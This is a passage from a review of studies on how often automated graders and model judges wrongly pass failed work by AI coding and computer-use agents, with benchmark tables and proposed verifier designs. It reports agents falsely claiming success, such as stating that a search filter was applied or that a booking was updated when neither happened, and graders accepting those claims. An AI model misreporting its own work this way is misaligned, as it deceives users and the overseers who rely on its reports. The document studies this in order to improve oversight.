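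The filtering may also have made voters look less reliable. Li and colleagues had removed pairs in which one page was blank, and a voter and an expert will nearly always agree on such pairs.

The checklist raised the experts' agreement with each other from 65% to 92%. This shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard may not have been the one users cared about. About half of the items on an average checklist concern static elements such as headings and images.

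Human votes are still widely used. By 19 June 2026, the web development leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 391,241 votes on 90 models. That many votes will average out individual carelessness, but they won't correct a bias towards attractive pages if most voters share it. Automated scores can inherit the same bias. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 measures of a web application into one score, using weights aligned with human preferences.

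### Whether a feature works

A preference doesn't show whether a particular feature works, so Li and colleagues built a separate test of 502 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to five tasks for each of 105 requests, each with an expected result, such as clicking a "Market" tab and seeing a list of cryptocurrencies. A person tried every task on a live page and found that 279 could be done and 223 couldn't.

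The model graders then judged the same cases. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 read the page's code without running it, while UI-TARS-1.5 operated the page in a browser. The table's counts of false passes and false fails are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | GPT-4.1, code | DeepSeek-V3, code | UI-TARS-1.5, browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.0% | 93.5% | 70.3% |
| Precision | 72.1% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
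| Overall accuracy | 75.1% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| False passes (of 223) | 97 | 114 | 42 |
| False fails (of 279) | 28 | 18 | 83 |

GPT-4.1 and the browser agent have the same overall accuracy, but GPT-4.1 passed 44% of the cases that should fail, while the browser agent passed 19%. The browser agent lets less broken work through but rejects more good work, so the choice between them depends on which mistake someone most wants to avoid.

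GPT-4.1's errors come from code that is present but doesn't work. In 36% of the failed cases, the page had the relevant element but it did nothing useful, such as an editor showing a question that the user couldn't change. The code for such a page can include a text field and a function with a suitable name, so a reader finds what the task mentions and passes the page. It is much harder to tell, without running the code, whether the function runs at the right moment and changes the right thing.

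The browser agent's errors come mostly from using the browser poorly. It reports that a task is impossible when it can't find a menu, runs out of steps, or misreads the screen after a click, even though a person could do the task easily. Its false fails therefore depend on its skill with a browser as well as the quality of the page.

Some of the labels are debatable. In one case, scrolling up through a chat was supposed to log the user out, and the case was labeled "fail" because no sensible page would do that. Cases with an unreasonable, ambiguous or overly detailed task make up about 8% of the failures, too few to explain the difference between the graders.

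Li and colleagues also tried combining the two methods. For items about interactive behaviour, their combined grader passed an item if either the code reader or the browser agent passed it. This raised agreement with the experts' choices between applications by a little over one point. But compared with either grader alone, this rule can only add passes. If the code reader passes a broken button, the combined grader passes it too, even when the browser agent has clicked it and seen nothing happen.

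### Agreement on single test steps

The browser agent behind Vibe Code Bench makes the same kind of judgement on every substep of a test. Tran and colleagues checked its judgements on 18 generated applications, three for each of six specifications, with 1,401 substeps in all. For each application, two of the three human reviewers carried out every substep in a browser, without access to the code or the developer console. Four models then graded the same applications through the browser agent.

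Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's regular grader at the time, agreed with the reviewers on 86.4% of substeps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with them on 86.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.7% and GPT-5.2 on only 36.1%. The reviewers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6%.

Random pass-or-fail verdicts would give 50% agreement. GPT-5.2 reached only about 36%, so reversing all its verdicts would have raised its agreement to about 64%. A capable model is unlikely to misjudge screens that badly. A more plausible explanation is that a fault in how it worked with the browser software made it give the same verdict for almost every application, though Tran and colleagues don't identify the cause. A benchmark that had chosen GPT-5.2 as its grader without a study like theirs would have published meaningless scores.

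The choice of grader doesn't always matter much. On Vision2Web's full-stack sites, He and colleagues replaced GLM-4.6V, the model behind their browser tests, with GPT-5 Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6's functional score fell from 48.6 to 46.6, and GPT-5.4's rose from 28.6 to 29.3.

Even the good agreement figures don't separate false passes from false fails. They can also include shared errors, because the reviewers and the browser agent both saw only the interface. Both would pass version C of the note form, for example, and that would count as agreement.

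### Reviewing only the failures

Since November 2026, Vals AI has had a second judge review the failed checks in Vibe Code Bench, but not the passed ones. It makes sense to start with failures because, under the new scoring rule, one wrongly failed substep fails the whole workflow. If the browser agent wrongly failed 2% of working substeps, independently of each other, about 18% of working ten-step workflows would fail. Under the old rule, which forgave one failure in ten, fewer than 2% would have failed.

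If a second judge that made no mistakes re-examined every case UI-TARS-1.5 failed in the feasibility test, it would turn all 83 false fails into passes and raise overall accuracy from 75% to 92%. The 42 false passes would remain, because the second judge would not re-examine the cases that UI-TARS-1.5 passed.

A real second judge would also make mistakes. UI-TARS-1.5 correctly failed about 181 cases. If the second judge overturned one in ten of those, it would add about 18 false passes to the existing 42. Vibe Code Bench counts a failure only if the recorded evidence supports it, so this could happen there when a feature is broken but the screenshots don't show it clearly.

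### When the people see what the grader sees

An audit in *EvoWeb* (2026) shows how much an agreement figure can depend on the evidence human graders use. *EvoWeb* is a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly change existing web applications. For the audit, annotators graded 300 tests as failed, partly passed or passed. They saw the browser agent's screenshots and recorded actions but not the benchmark's verdict, and opened the application when the screenshots weren't enough.

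| How the annotator decided | Tests | Agreement with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| From the screenshots and recorded actions | 261 | 95.0% |
| After inspecting the live application | 39 | 38.5% |

The combined figure of about 88% hides the difference between the two groups. The 39 tests aren't a random sample. Annotators opened the application only when the evidence was poor, and a grader working from that evidence would naturally do badly. The 95% may overstate how well the grader did on the other 261 tests, because people and grader relied on the same screenshots and both would have missed any fault the screenshots didn't show. The audit doesn't show how many of those verdicts would have changed if someone had opened the application every time.

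The errors also raised scores on tests of whether parts of an application work together. The benchmark's average on these tests was 0.770 out of 1, while the annotators' was 0.720. On tests of single functions, the two averages were almost equal.

The automated judge in *JoyFrontBench* (November 2026) agreed with people on 83.5% of 726 pass-or-fail criteria from 30 problems. Two evaluators labelled each criterion independently, without knowing which model had built the application, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge also compared two applications on each of 15 tasks and matched the human verdict on 13. Fifteen tasks are too few to show whether comparing two applications is still easier for models than grading one at a time.

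Some studies check a grader against itself instead of against people. Dou and colleagues had their judge restart and operate the same applications three times, grading each of 999 checklist items every time, and they describe the grades as stable. In one task, the judge filled a list to its limit of six in every session, saw that the application blocked a seventh item without any message, and gave the same middling grade each time. A useful grader must be stable, but stable grades can still be wrong, since a judge that never reloads the page would wrongly pass version B of the note form all three times.

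### Exploring first and scoring afterwards

Giving a browser agent a checklist directs its testing but also limits what it will notice. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has one agent explore the application without seeing any acceptance criteria, then scores the record of its visit. The benchmark has 369 requests from real users and 5,088 criteria.

1. **Add counters.** A tool inserts a counter next to every statement in the application's JavaScript code, so that the researchers can see which parts of the code have run. This share is the code coverage.
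2. **Explore.** An agent uses the application as a software tester would, for up to 100 steps. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try next.
3. **Build a map.** A program merges screens that are essentially the same and records which actions lead from one to another.
4. **Score.** Model judges rate appearance from up to five screenshots, and usability from the record of the visit. A further agent decides whether the application meets each criterion, and must cite evidence from the running application. Code that never ran doesn't count.

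The counters address the browser agent's main weakness in the feasibility test, which is that its report doesn't distinguish a missing feature from one it failed to find. If the code for a feature exists but hasn't run, the explorer gets another chance to find it. On 360 applications by Claude Opus 5, this guidance reduced the number in which less than 90% of functions were run from 139 to 99. The number below 70% fell only from 17 to 15, and those applications usually had a fault that would also have stopped a human user, such as an error on the opening page.

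Coverage measures whether code ran, not whether it did the right thing. In version B of the note form, clicking Save could run the whole save function and still store nothing. The benchmark also includes only applications without a backend, so it doesn't test whether data reach a server.

To compare the scores with human judgement, Liu and colleagues took 197 pairs of applications from an internal copy of the arena. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they considered wrong. People preferred the higher-scoring application in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. Agreement was 73.8% for the 65 pairs with the closest scores and 98% for the 50 with the widest score gaps.

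The 85.3% and GPT-4.1's 70.3% on the WebDevJudge pairs come from tests that differ in more than the grader. In WebCraftBench, one application always scores higher, so guessing would get about half the pairs right, whereas a sixth of the WebDevJudge pairs are ties that a grader has to recognise. Correcting careless votes probably raised the 85.3% too.

People chose the application they preferred rather than judging whether each one worked. Appearance accounts for a third of the overall score, and the functional criteria for only a ninth. Agreement with people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that the functional verdicts are right.

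In the one disagreement among the 50 most clearly separated pairs, the human voter preferred a polished game that crashed as soon as the player began to a plainer Sudoku that worked. The reviewers let the vote stand. The comparison of arena votes with expert labels couldn't isolate cases like this, but even here the vote doesn't show whether the person saw the crash and forgave it or never started playing.

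Liu and colleagues' scores for 17 models also show that appearance is a weak guide to whether a single application is usable. Across individual applications, the correlation between appearance and usability was only 0.36. It rose to 0.85 when they averaged each model's applications, so someone who chooses between models on appearance will often choose one that also builds usable applications.

Replacing the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with Gemini 3.7 Flash left 130 of the 136 pairs of models in the same order but raised the average usability score from 60.1 to 75.7. Both judges had the same records of the same applications. The difference in scores hardly matters for a leaderboard, but it matters a great deal for acceptance, because a pass mark of 70 would reject the average application under Claude and accept it under Gemini.

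### Whether agents find the defects themselves

Users who generate an application often have no checklist for testing it. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the original request and the finished application, and asked them to write tests and run them in a browser. The 100 applications came from Lovable, a service that builds websites from written requests. People had written 1,750 test items for these applications and found that 448 failed. They had kept revising applications with few defects, so the 26% failure rate doesn't describe Lovable's usual output.

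In this benchmark a "positive" is a defect, which reverses how the term has been used for graders so far. Recall is the share of real defects that the agent reports, and each defect it misses is a false pass. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Kong and colleagues also repeated the test with the human-written checklist, which told the agents exactly what to examine. The percentages are averages over the applications.

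| Model | Own checklist: defects found | Own checklist: correct reports | Human checklist: defects found | Human checklist: correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 25.8% | 63.4% | 47.0% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 24.6% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 44.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% | 32.1% | 47.4% | 61.0% |

Working alone, the best of ten models missed two-thirds of the defects. Most of its reports were also false alarms, often because it mistook slow page updates for failures. Its precision was 25.8%, about what it would have got by reporting items from the human checklist at random. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 26.4%. All ten models date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

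Many defects escaped because no test checked for them. The models' own checklists covered at most 66% of the human items, and an item without a test counts as a pass. Coverage was worst for requirements that the request only implied. For instance, a meeting-room booking system shouldn't let two people reserve the same room for overlapping times, even if the request doesn't say so. This fault is easy to see once someone thinks of making the second booking. GPT-5.1 found 27.5% of the violations of such implied rules with its own checklist and 76.5% with the human one.

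Even with the human checklist, GPT-5.1 passed more than a third of the defects, about twice the rate at which UI-TARS-1.5 passed failed cases in the feasibility test. GPT-5.1's tasks were harder, since it had to work through about 17 items in one long session on a multi-page application, while UI-TARS-1.5 had one task at a time. Kong and colleagues also found that models tend to assume a feature is correct when they have seen no explicit evidence either way.

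Making more browser calls didn't by itself help models find more defects. GPT-5.2 averaged 62 calls per application and found 25.2% of the defects, while GPT-5.1 averaged 23 and found 33.3%.

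## How often graders pass failed agent runs

A grader can open a generated application and try it. When an agent books a flight or changes a setting in existing software, the grader usually has only the trajectory, which in these studies often includes the agent's written reasoning. The grader then can't reload a page or reopen the settings screen to see whether a change lasted.

### Web agents in 2025

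*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs in which four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on websites. The tasks included finding a product in a shop and filtering records in an office system. Six experts on web agents labelled the runs from the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough.

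Most of the 12 model graders read the agent's actions and reasoning and saw the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields). At least three in ten of the runs that each grader passed had failed. GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree had the highest precision, at 69.8% (the share of the runs it passed that had succeeded), and a recall of 83.1% (the share of successful runs that it passed).

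The tasks also came with programmed checks, which compare the agent's answer or the final state of the site with what the task's designer expected. Their precision was higher, at 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%. In one task, an agent failed because it gave the expected answer, "Acadia National Park", in a full sentence and the check required an exact match.

Readers can calculate the number of mistakes from the published percentages for the three largest task sets, which supply 934 of the 1,106 test runs.

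| | GPT-4o grader | Programmed checks |
|---|---|---|
| False passes (of 684 failed runs) | 102 (15%) | 29 (4%) |
| False fails (of 250 successful runs) | 47 (19%) | 120 (48%) |

The GPT-4o grader and the programmed checks also both wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent on WebArena, which uses private copies of common kinds of website. The experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The grader reported 50.0% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and the programmed checks reported 25.6% and 29.5%.

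In many false passes, the grader repeated something the agent had written. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the grader accepted this. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it. Seeing the final page seems to have helped little in a test with the smaller model GPT-4o mini, whose precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of that page and 60.7% with no view of the page at all.

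Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, questioned the success rates near 90% that developers had reported on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. They assembled *Online-Mind2Web*, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and ran six agents on it. At least two people labelled each run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled any disagreement. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61.3% of its runs, Claude Computer Use 3.7 in 56.3%, and the other four agents in between 28% and 31%.

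Harder tasks explain part of the drop. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from the new set. Lenient grading probably explains another part. WebVoyager's model grader, using GPT-4o, agreed with people on only 73.9% of the new runs. It read the agent's final response and often passed failed runs when that response described things that hadn't happened.

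Xue and colleagues' own grader, WebJudge, lists the task's key requirements, then scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It bases its verdict on the requirements, those screenshots and the list of actions, but not on the agent's final response. It agreed with people on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o as its model and 85.7% with o4-mini.

The false pass rates behind these two figures differ widely. For Operator, the GPT-4o version disagreed with people on 18.2% of runs and reported a success rate 10.5 points too high. False passes and false fails therefore add up to 18.2 points and differ by 10.5, so false passes make up about 14.4 points. People judged 38.7% of Operator's runs to be failures, which means the grader passed about 37% of the failed runs. The same calculation for all six agents shows that the GPT-4o version passed about 20% of failed runs and the o4-mini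 version about 9%. The o4-mini version was stricter throughout, and also rejected about 23% of successful runs, compared with 11% for GPT-4o.

When Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on the *AgentRewardBench* runs, the o4-mini version had a precision of 82.0%, close to that of the programmed checks. Like those checks, it rejected many runs that the experts had accepted.

### Twenty-seven graders on the same runs

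*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 VLMs as graders of 1,019 agent runs on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu desktops. Three computer-science graduate students independently labelled each run from its full record, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. By these labels, 440 runs succeeded and 579 failed. Each VLM received the last five screenshots of a run and the text of all the agent's actions and reasoning.

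The table gives the results for six of the graders. The last column covers only a subset of 284 hard runs, 198 of which failed.

| Grader | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Failed hard runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 12.1% | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% |
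| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% |

Of the 27 graders, 23 passed a larger share of failed runs than the share of successful runs they rejected. False passes outnumbered false fails by three to one across all graders, and by about two to one among the strongest. Every grader's most common mistake was passing a run in which the agent had stopped before finishing the task.

The hard runs are mostly cases on which the annotators first disagreed, and Sun and colleagues deliberately included many failures whose records look like successes. Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 60 of the 198 hard failures (about 30%) but only about four of the other 381 (about 1%). Its overall false positive rate of 11% therefore depends on the share of hard failures in the set. Its accuracy on the hard runs was 69.7%, the same as a grader would get by failing every run.

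Showing the graders more screenshots made little difference to their accuracy. As the number of final screenshots rose from one to sixteen, each grader's accuracy varied by two or three points with no trend. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. These replacements reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts, but rerunning a grader on the same input with some randomness reversed 6% to 9%.

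A likely reason is that extra screenshots, like a longer video, help only if one of them shows the fault. Sun and colleagues report accuracy for this test, not false positive rates, so more screenshots might still have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

Text mattered much more. When Sun and colleagues removed the written actions and reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. When they removed only the reasoning, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Several graders passed a failed run in which the task required the command `git status`. The agent's account implied that it had run the command, but the screenshots showed that the command never appeared in the terminal.

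### Whether the agent's own account misleads graders

Sun and colleagues conclude that graders pass failed runs because they trust the agent's claim to have finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this in customer service. The agents change bookings and orders through text commands, and the benchmark compares the resulting database with the correct one. In 36% of 1,730 failed runs, the agent told the customer it had done the job.

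Five models then graded a sample of 295 runs from their text. Runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whether or not they had succeeded. If one run falsely claimed success and another really succeeded, the best grader would rate the first as more likely to have failed only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No grader exceeded 65% even when Advani removed the closing message, or everything the agent had written, so the agent's claims are only part of the difficulty.

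*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used recordings with no written reasoning. People recorded themselves doing pairs of similar desktop tasks, and the researchers swapped the two instructions. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone competently making the logo with a pentagon. After human review, the collection had 523 matching and 850 mismatched items, with a median length of 121 steps.

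The main test uses 528 of these items, chosen because three other models often misjudged them. GPT-5.5, with tools for searching the screenshots and actions, passed 10.0% of the mismatched items and rejected 28.2% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.7, also with tools, passed 24.6% and rejected 23.3%. Qwen 3.6 35B, which received the whole record at once, passed 56.1% and rejected 4.8%. A long, orderly run of the wrong task can evidently be enough for a false pass, even without a misleading account from the agent.

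### Kinds of mistake on phones

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, studied 931 runs in 68 Android apps. Nine graduate students, two to four per run, judged 492 of the runs to be successes and 439 to be failures. The researchers combined six grading methods with five models to make 30 graders. One method used only the last screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen, another relied mainly on text, and the researchers' own simple method showed the model up to 48 screenshots from the whole run. Precision, the share of runs passed by a grader that were actually successes, ranged from 73.3% to 92.3%.

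To find out why graders fail, Wang and colleagues looked at the runs that at least four of the five older methods misjudged. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini as the model and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Mistake | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False passes** | | **18** | **71** |
| Missed constraint | The task asks for the nearest car park, and the agent opens any car park | 5 | 27 |
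| Partial completion | The agent types a note and never saves it | 5 | 27 |
| Screen resembles the target | The flight results look right, but the agent never identifies the cheapest | 8 | 17 |
| **False fails** | | **30** | **7** |
| Too much weight on the last screen | The agent creates a folder, then moves to another screen | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar form of success | The task only requires opening a new conversation, and the grader expects a sent message | 9 | 4 |
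| Change not visible | The agent adds songs to a queue and never opens the queue | 7 | 1 |
| No visual confirmation | No screenshot shows the account set to private | 2 | 1 |

The unsaved note closely resembles version B of the note form. The editor showed the right file name and text, but the file didn't exist on the phone. The queue of songs is the reverse case, because the change was real but no screenshot showed it.

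The paper describes the two models' failures as opposite because, overall, GPT-5-mini's errors were mostly rejections of good runs and Qwen2.5-VL's were mostly passes of bad ones. However, 17 of GPT-5-mini's 18 false passes are also among Qwen2.5-VL's 71, so rechecking GPT-5-mini's passes with Qwen2.5-VL would have caught few of these mistakes. The counts leave out runs that misled only some of the methods, so they don't show what share of all errors each type makes up.

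### High agreement with many false passes

The best of the 30 graders used Gemini 3 Flash with the researchers' simple method and agreed with the human labels on 90.9% of runs. The table compares it with two graders that agreed on about 80%. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Grader | Agreement | False passes (of 439) | False fails (of 492) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 67 (15%) | 18 (4%) |
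| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 176 (40%) | 9 (2%) |
| AndroidArena method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 32 (7%) | 163 (33%) |

The best grader correctly judged 96% of successful runs and 85% of failed runs, so the average of about 91% overstates its accuracy on failed runs. Of the other two graders, the one with higher agreement passes more than five times as many failed runs as the other.

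The weakest agent in the study succeeded in 14% of its runs on one set of tasks. At the best grader's error rates, half of that agent's passing grades would go to failed runs.

A high false positive rate matters less for ranking agents than for accepting a single run. Wang and colleagues compared each grader's ranking of 24 agent-benchmark pairs with the ranking from human labels. The correlation was 0.97 for the best grader, 0.92 for the lenient Qwen2.5-VL grader and 0.69 for the strict Claude grader.

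### How far to trust the labels

People also find these runs hard to judge. In *OSReward*, two annotators agreed on 83.3% of runs before discussion, and all three agreed on 75%. If their mistakes were independent, 83.3% agreement would mean each annotator was right about 91% of the time, close to the best model's accuracy. The final labels should be more reliable, because senior reviewers examined every disputed run and discarded 109 runs with quality problems. When reviewers later re-examined 373 candidates for the hard subset, they still found 18 wrong labels.

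Wrong labels can make a grader look worse than it is. If 5% of the runs labelled as failures had succeeded, a perfect grader would appear to have a 5% false positive rate. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of Claude Opus 4.8's 11% rate, especially since nearly all its apparent false passes are among the hard runs.

Human labels can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. In *OSReward*, the mobile study and the check of Vibe Code Bench's browser agent, people and graders worked mainly from the same evidence, so they could make the same mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* let its experts open the website in doubtful cases, which reduces this risk, but only when someone suspects a problem.

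Programmed checks can read stored data, but their reliability varies with what they compare. In the mobile study, the AndroidWorld benchmark's checks, which inspect the state of the phone, agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of runs. By contrast, the web benchmarks' checks, which included exact matches of an agent's wording, had a recall of only 55.9%. On desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues found that even the best model graders disagreed with existing benchmarks' checks on about a quarter of runs, but they couldn't establish how many of these disagreements came from errors in the checks.

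The studies also apply different standards. *OSReward* fails an agent that answers correctly from memory, because its rules require the agent to confirm the answer in the software. Another study might call the same run a success. In *AgentHorizon*, reviewers rejected 327 of the 850 recordings as examples of success because they couldn't resolve doubts about them, even though people had made every recording to carry out its instruction.

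### Whether stronger models have narrowed the problem

The best evidence of progress comes from different models grading the same runs. In *OSReward*, GPT-4o (released in 2024) passed 31% of failed runs, while GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) each passed 12%. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 mainly by rejecting fewer successful runs, 8% compared with 13%. Newer models may pass fewer failed runs.

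A larger model isn't necessarily stricter. Qwen3-VL-235B passed 45% of the failed runs, while Qwen3-VL-8B, with about a thirtieth as many parameters, passed 40%. Weaker graders stay in use partly because of cost. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts needed for one modest training run would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5.

Comparing precision across studies can suggest progress where there is none. The best precision was about 70% in *AgentRewardBench*, and the mobile study's best overall grader reached 88%. But both graders passed about 15% of failed runs, if the *AgentRewardBench* figure is taken from its three largest sets of tasks. Precision differed mostly because agents succeeded in 27% of those runs and 53% of the mobile runs.

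Agents are improving too, and their remaining failures may be harder to recognise. In the *Online-Mind2Web* runs, the GPT-4o version of WebJudge passed about 37% of Operator's failures and 28% of Claude Computer Use 3.7's, compared with 14% to 21% for the four weaker agents. The stronger agents may produce more convincing failures, or they may fail on longer and harder tasks. Failures in longer runs do seem more likely to pass. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, eight graders together passed 37% of the failures among runs of more than 16 steps and 20% among shorter runs. The benchmark's own checks determined which runs had failed.

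*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a much lower rate. Three annotators rescored 480 runs that its grader had accepted, without seeing the grader's scores, and judged 475 to be full successes and five to be partial successes. Among 480 rejected runs, they found 25 full successes. The overall agreement of 97% implies that the grader accepted about half of all runs, which would put its false positive rate near 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 has a similar rate on the easier failures in *OSReward*, so the result may be due as much to the runs being easy to grade as to the grader's accuracy. Testing this grader on the 198 hard failures would help to separate these explanations.

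## Which changes to a grader reduce false passes

Many graders are lenient towards failed runs. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested models from more than 13 families as graders of web navigation, computer use and robotics, with more than 28 prompt templates. They found a strong tendency to approve whatever the agent had done, which they call agreement bias. Giving the models more computation before they answered didn't remove it.

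Their remedy is to have the model describe what doing the task well would generally look like before it sees any of the run, then judge the run with that description in front of it. For the note form, the model might write that the note should still be in the list after a reload. It is then more likely to notice that the run ended when "Saved" appeared, without a reload.

The method improved the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. In the best case, a grader that passed 40% of failed runs would pass 15%, but a typical gain is smaller. The description also adds no evidence about the run. If nobody reloaded the page during the run, the grader can flag the missing check but can't determine whether the note was saved.

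### Criteria first, then screenshots for each criterion

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, apply the same principle in the Universal Verifier, a grader for web tasks from Microsoft Research. When a single model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The Universal Verifier separates these jobs:

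1. **Write the criteria.** A model derives them from the task alone. Some are conditional. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the criterion for ordinary blueberries applies only when the organic ones are unavailable.
2. **Choose screenshots for each criterion.** The model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, then keeps the most relevant few for each. A screenshot from early in a long run can therefore still count.
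3. **Score the run twice.** The first score uses the agent's action history. The second adds the evidence from the screenshots, which outranks anything the agent claimed. In one run, this exposed an agent that had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
4. **Search for side effects.** A separate pass looks for consequential actions that nobody requested, such as adding a warranty to an order.
5. **Decide the outcome.** The model judges whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

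The verifier also separately scores how well the agent worked. An acceptance check needs to use the outcome instead, because an agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for its work even though the outcome is a failure.

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares the verifier with WebVoyager's grader and WebJudge, each in its original form and with the newer model GPT-5.2.

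| Grader and model | In-house set: failed runs passed | In-house set: successful runs rejected | Browserbase set: failed runs passed | Browserbase set: successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

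Using a newer model and improving the verifier's design can both reduce false passes. Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design and not its model, which understates the model's effect on false passes. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's grader closed about four-fifths of the gap in false passes with the Universal Verifier on the in-house set and three-fifths on the Browserbase set. On the in-house set, this was partly because the newer model rejected far more good runs, 44% instead of 24%. The Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds on that set. On the Browserbase set, it passed 8% of failed runs, while WebJudge with the same model passed 26% and rejected about the same share of good runs. The researchers informally estimate that better criteria produced about half of the verifier's gain in agreement with people.

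The 8% false-pass rate on the Browserbase labels is a better guide to new tasks than the 1% on the in-house labels, because the designer had tuned the verifier over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with those in-house labels. The in-house set also has only about 59 failed runs, so a 1% rate means one false pass or none. The Browserbase labels aren't fully independent of the verifier either, because the annotators saw its criteria, but not its scores, when judging each run.

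Only about one in six runs in the Browserbase set succeeded, so even at 8%, more than a third of the runs the verifier passed had actually failed.

The annotators then saw the verifier's reasoning and could change their outcome judgements. They reversed 16.6% of them, nearly always from success to failure, after reading about something they had missed. Some may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation, but the result also suggests that people looking at the same screenshots overlook failures.

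On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original grader gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, and the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. The verifier also rejects some good runs, so its lower figures aren't necessarily the true rates. Correcting GPT-5's 71.0% with the error rates from the Browserbase set would give an impossible 103%, so those error rates don't apply to every benchmark.

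### Deleting the agent's claims

The Universal Verifier keeps the agent's claims but gives them less weight than the screenshots. In Advani's customer-service study, deleting the agent's claims altogether helped the graders only a little. The table shows how often each grader correctly told a false success from a real one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Grader | Whole run | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's words |
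|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.6% | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3% | 55.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 53.4% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 52.1% | 54.5% |
| o3-mini | 47.8% | 55.4% | 55.0% |

Deleting the closing message helped four of the five graders, but with about 100 runs of each kind, differences of a few points may be chance. Deleting everything the agent wrote helped three graders and hurt two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 63.2% even when Advani gave it the benchmark's full task specification, so the graders' main problem wasn't that they didn't know what the task required.

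Advani got better results with a much simpler tool, a classifier trained on word patterns in labelled runs. When set to flag the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model grader at the same flagging rate. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms, so the classifier is useful for choosing which runs a person should check, but not for rejecting work by itself. It also learns the vocabulary of one setting, so its performance fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

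### Reading files and databases after the run

None of these changes lets the grader check whether a note is in the database. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the grader access to the machine after the agent has stopped.

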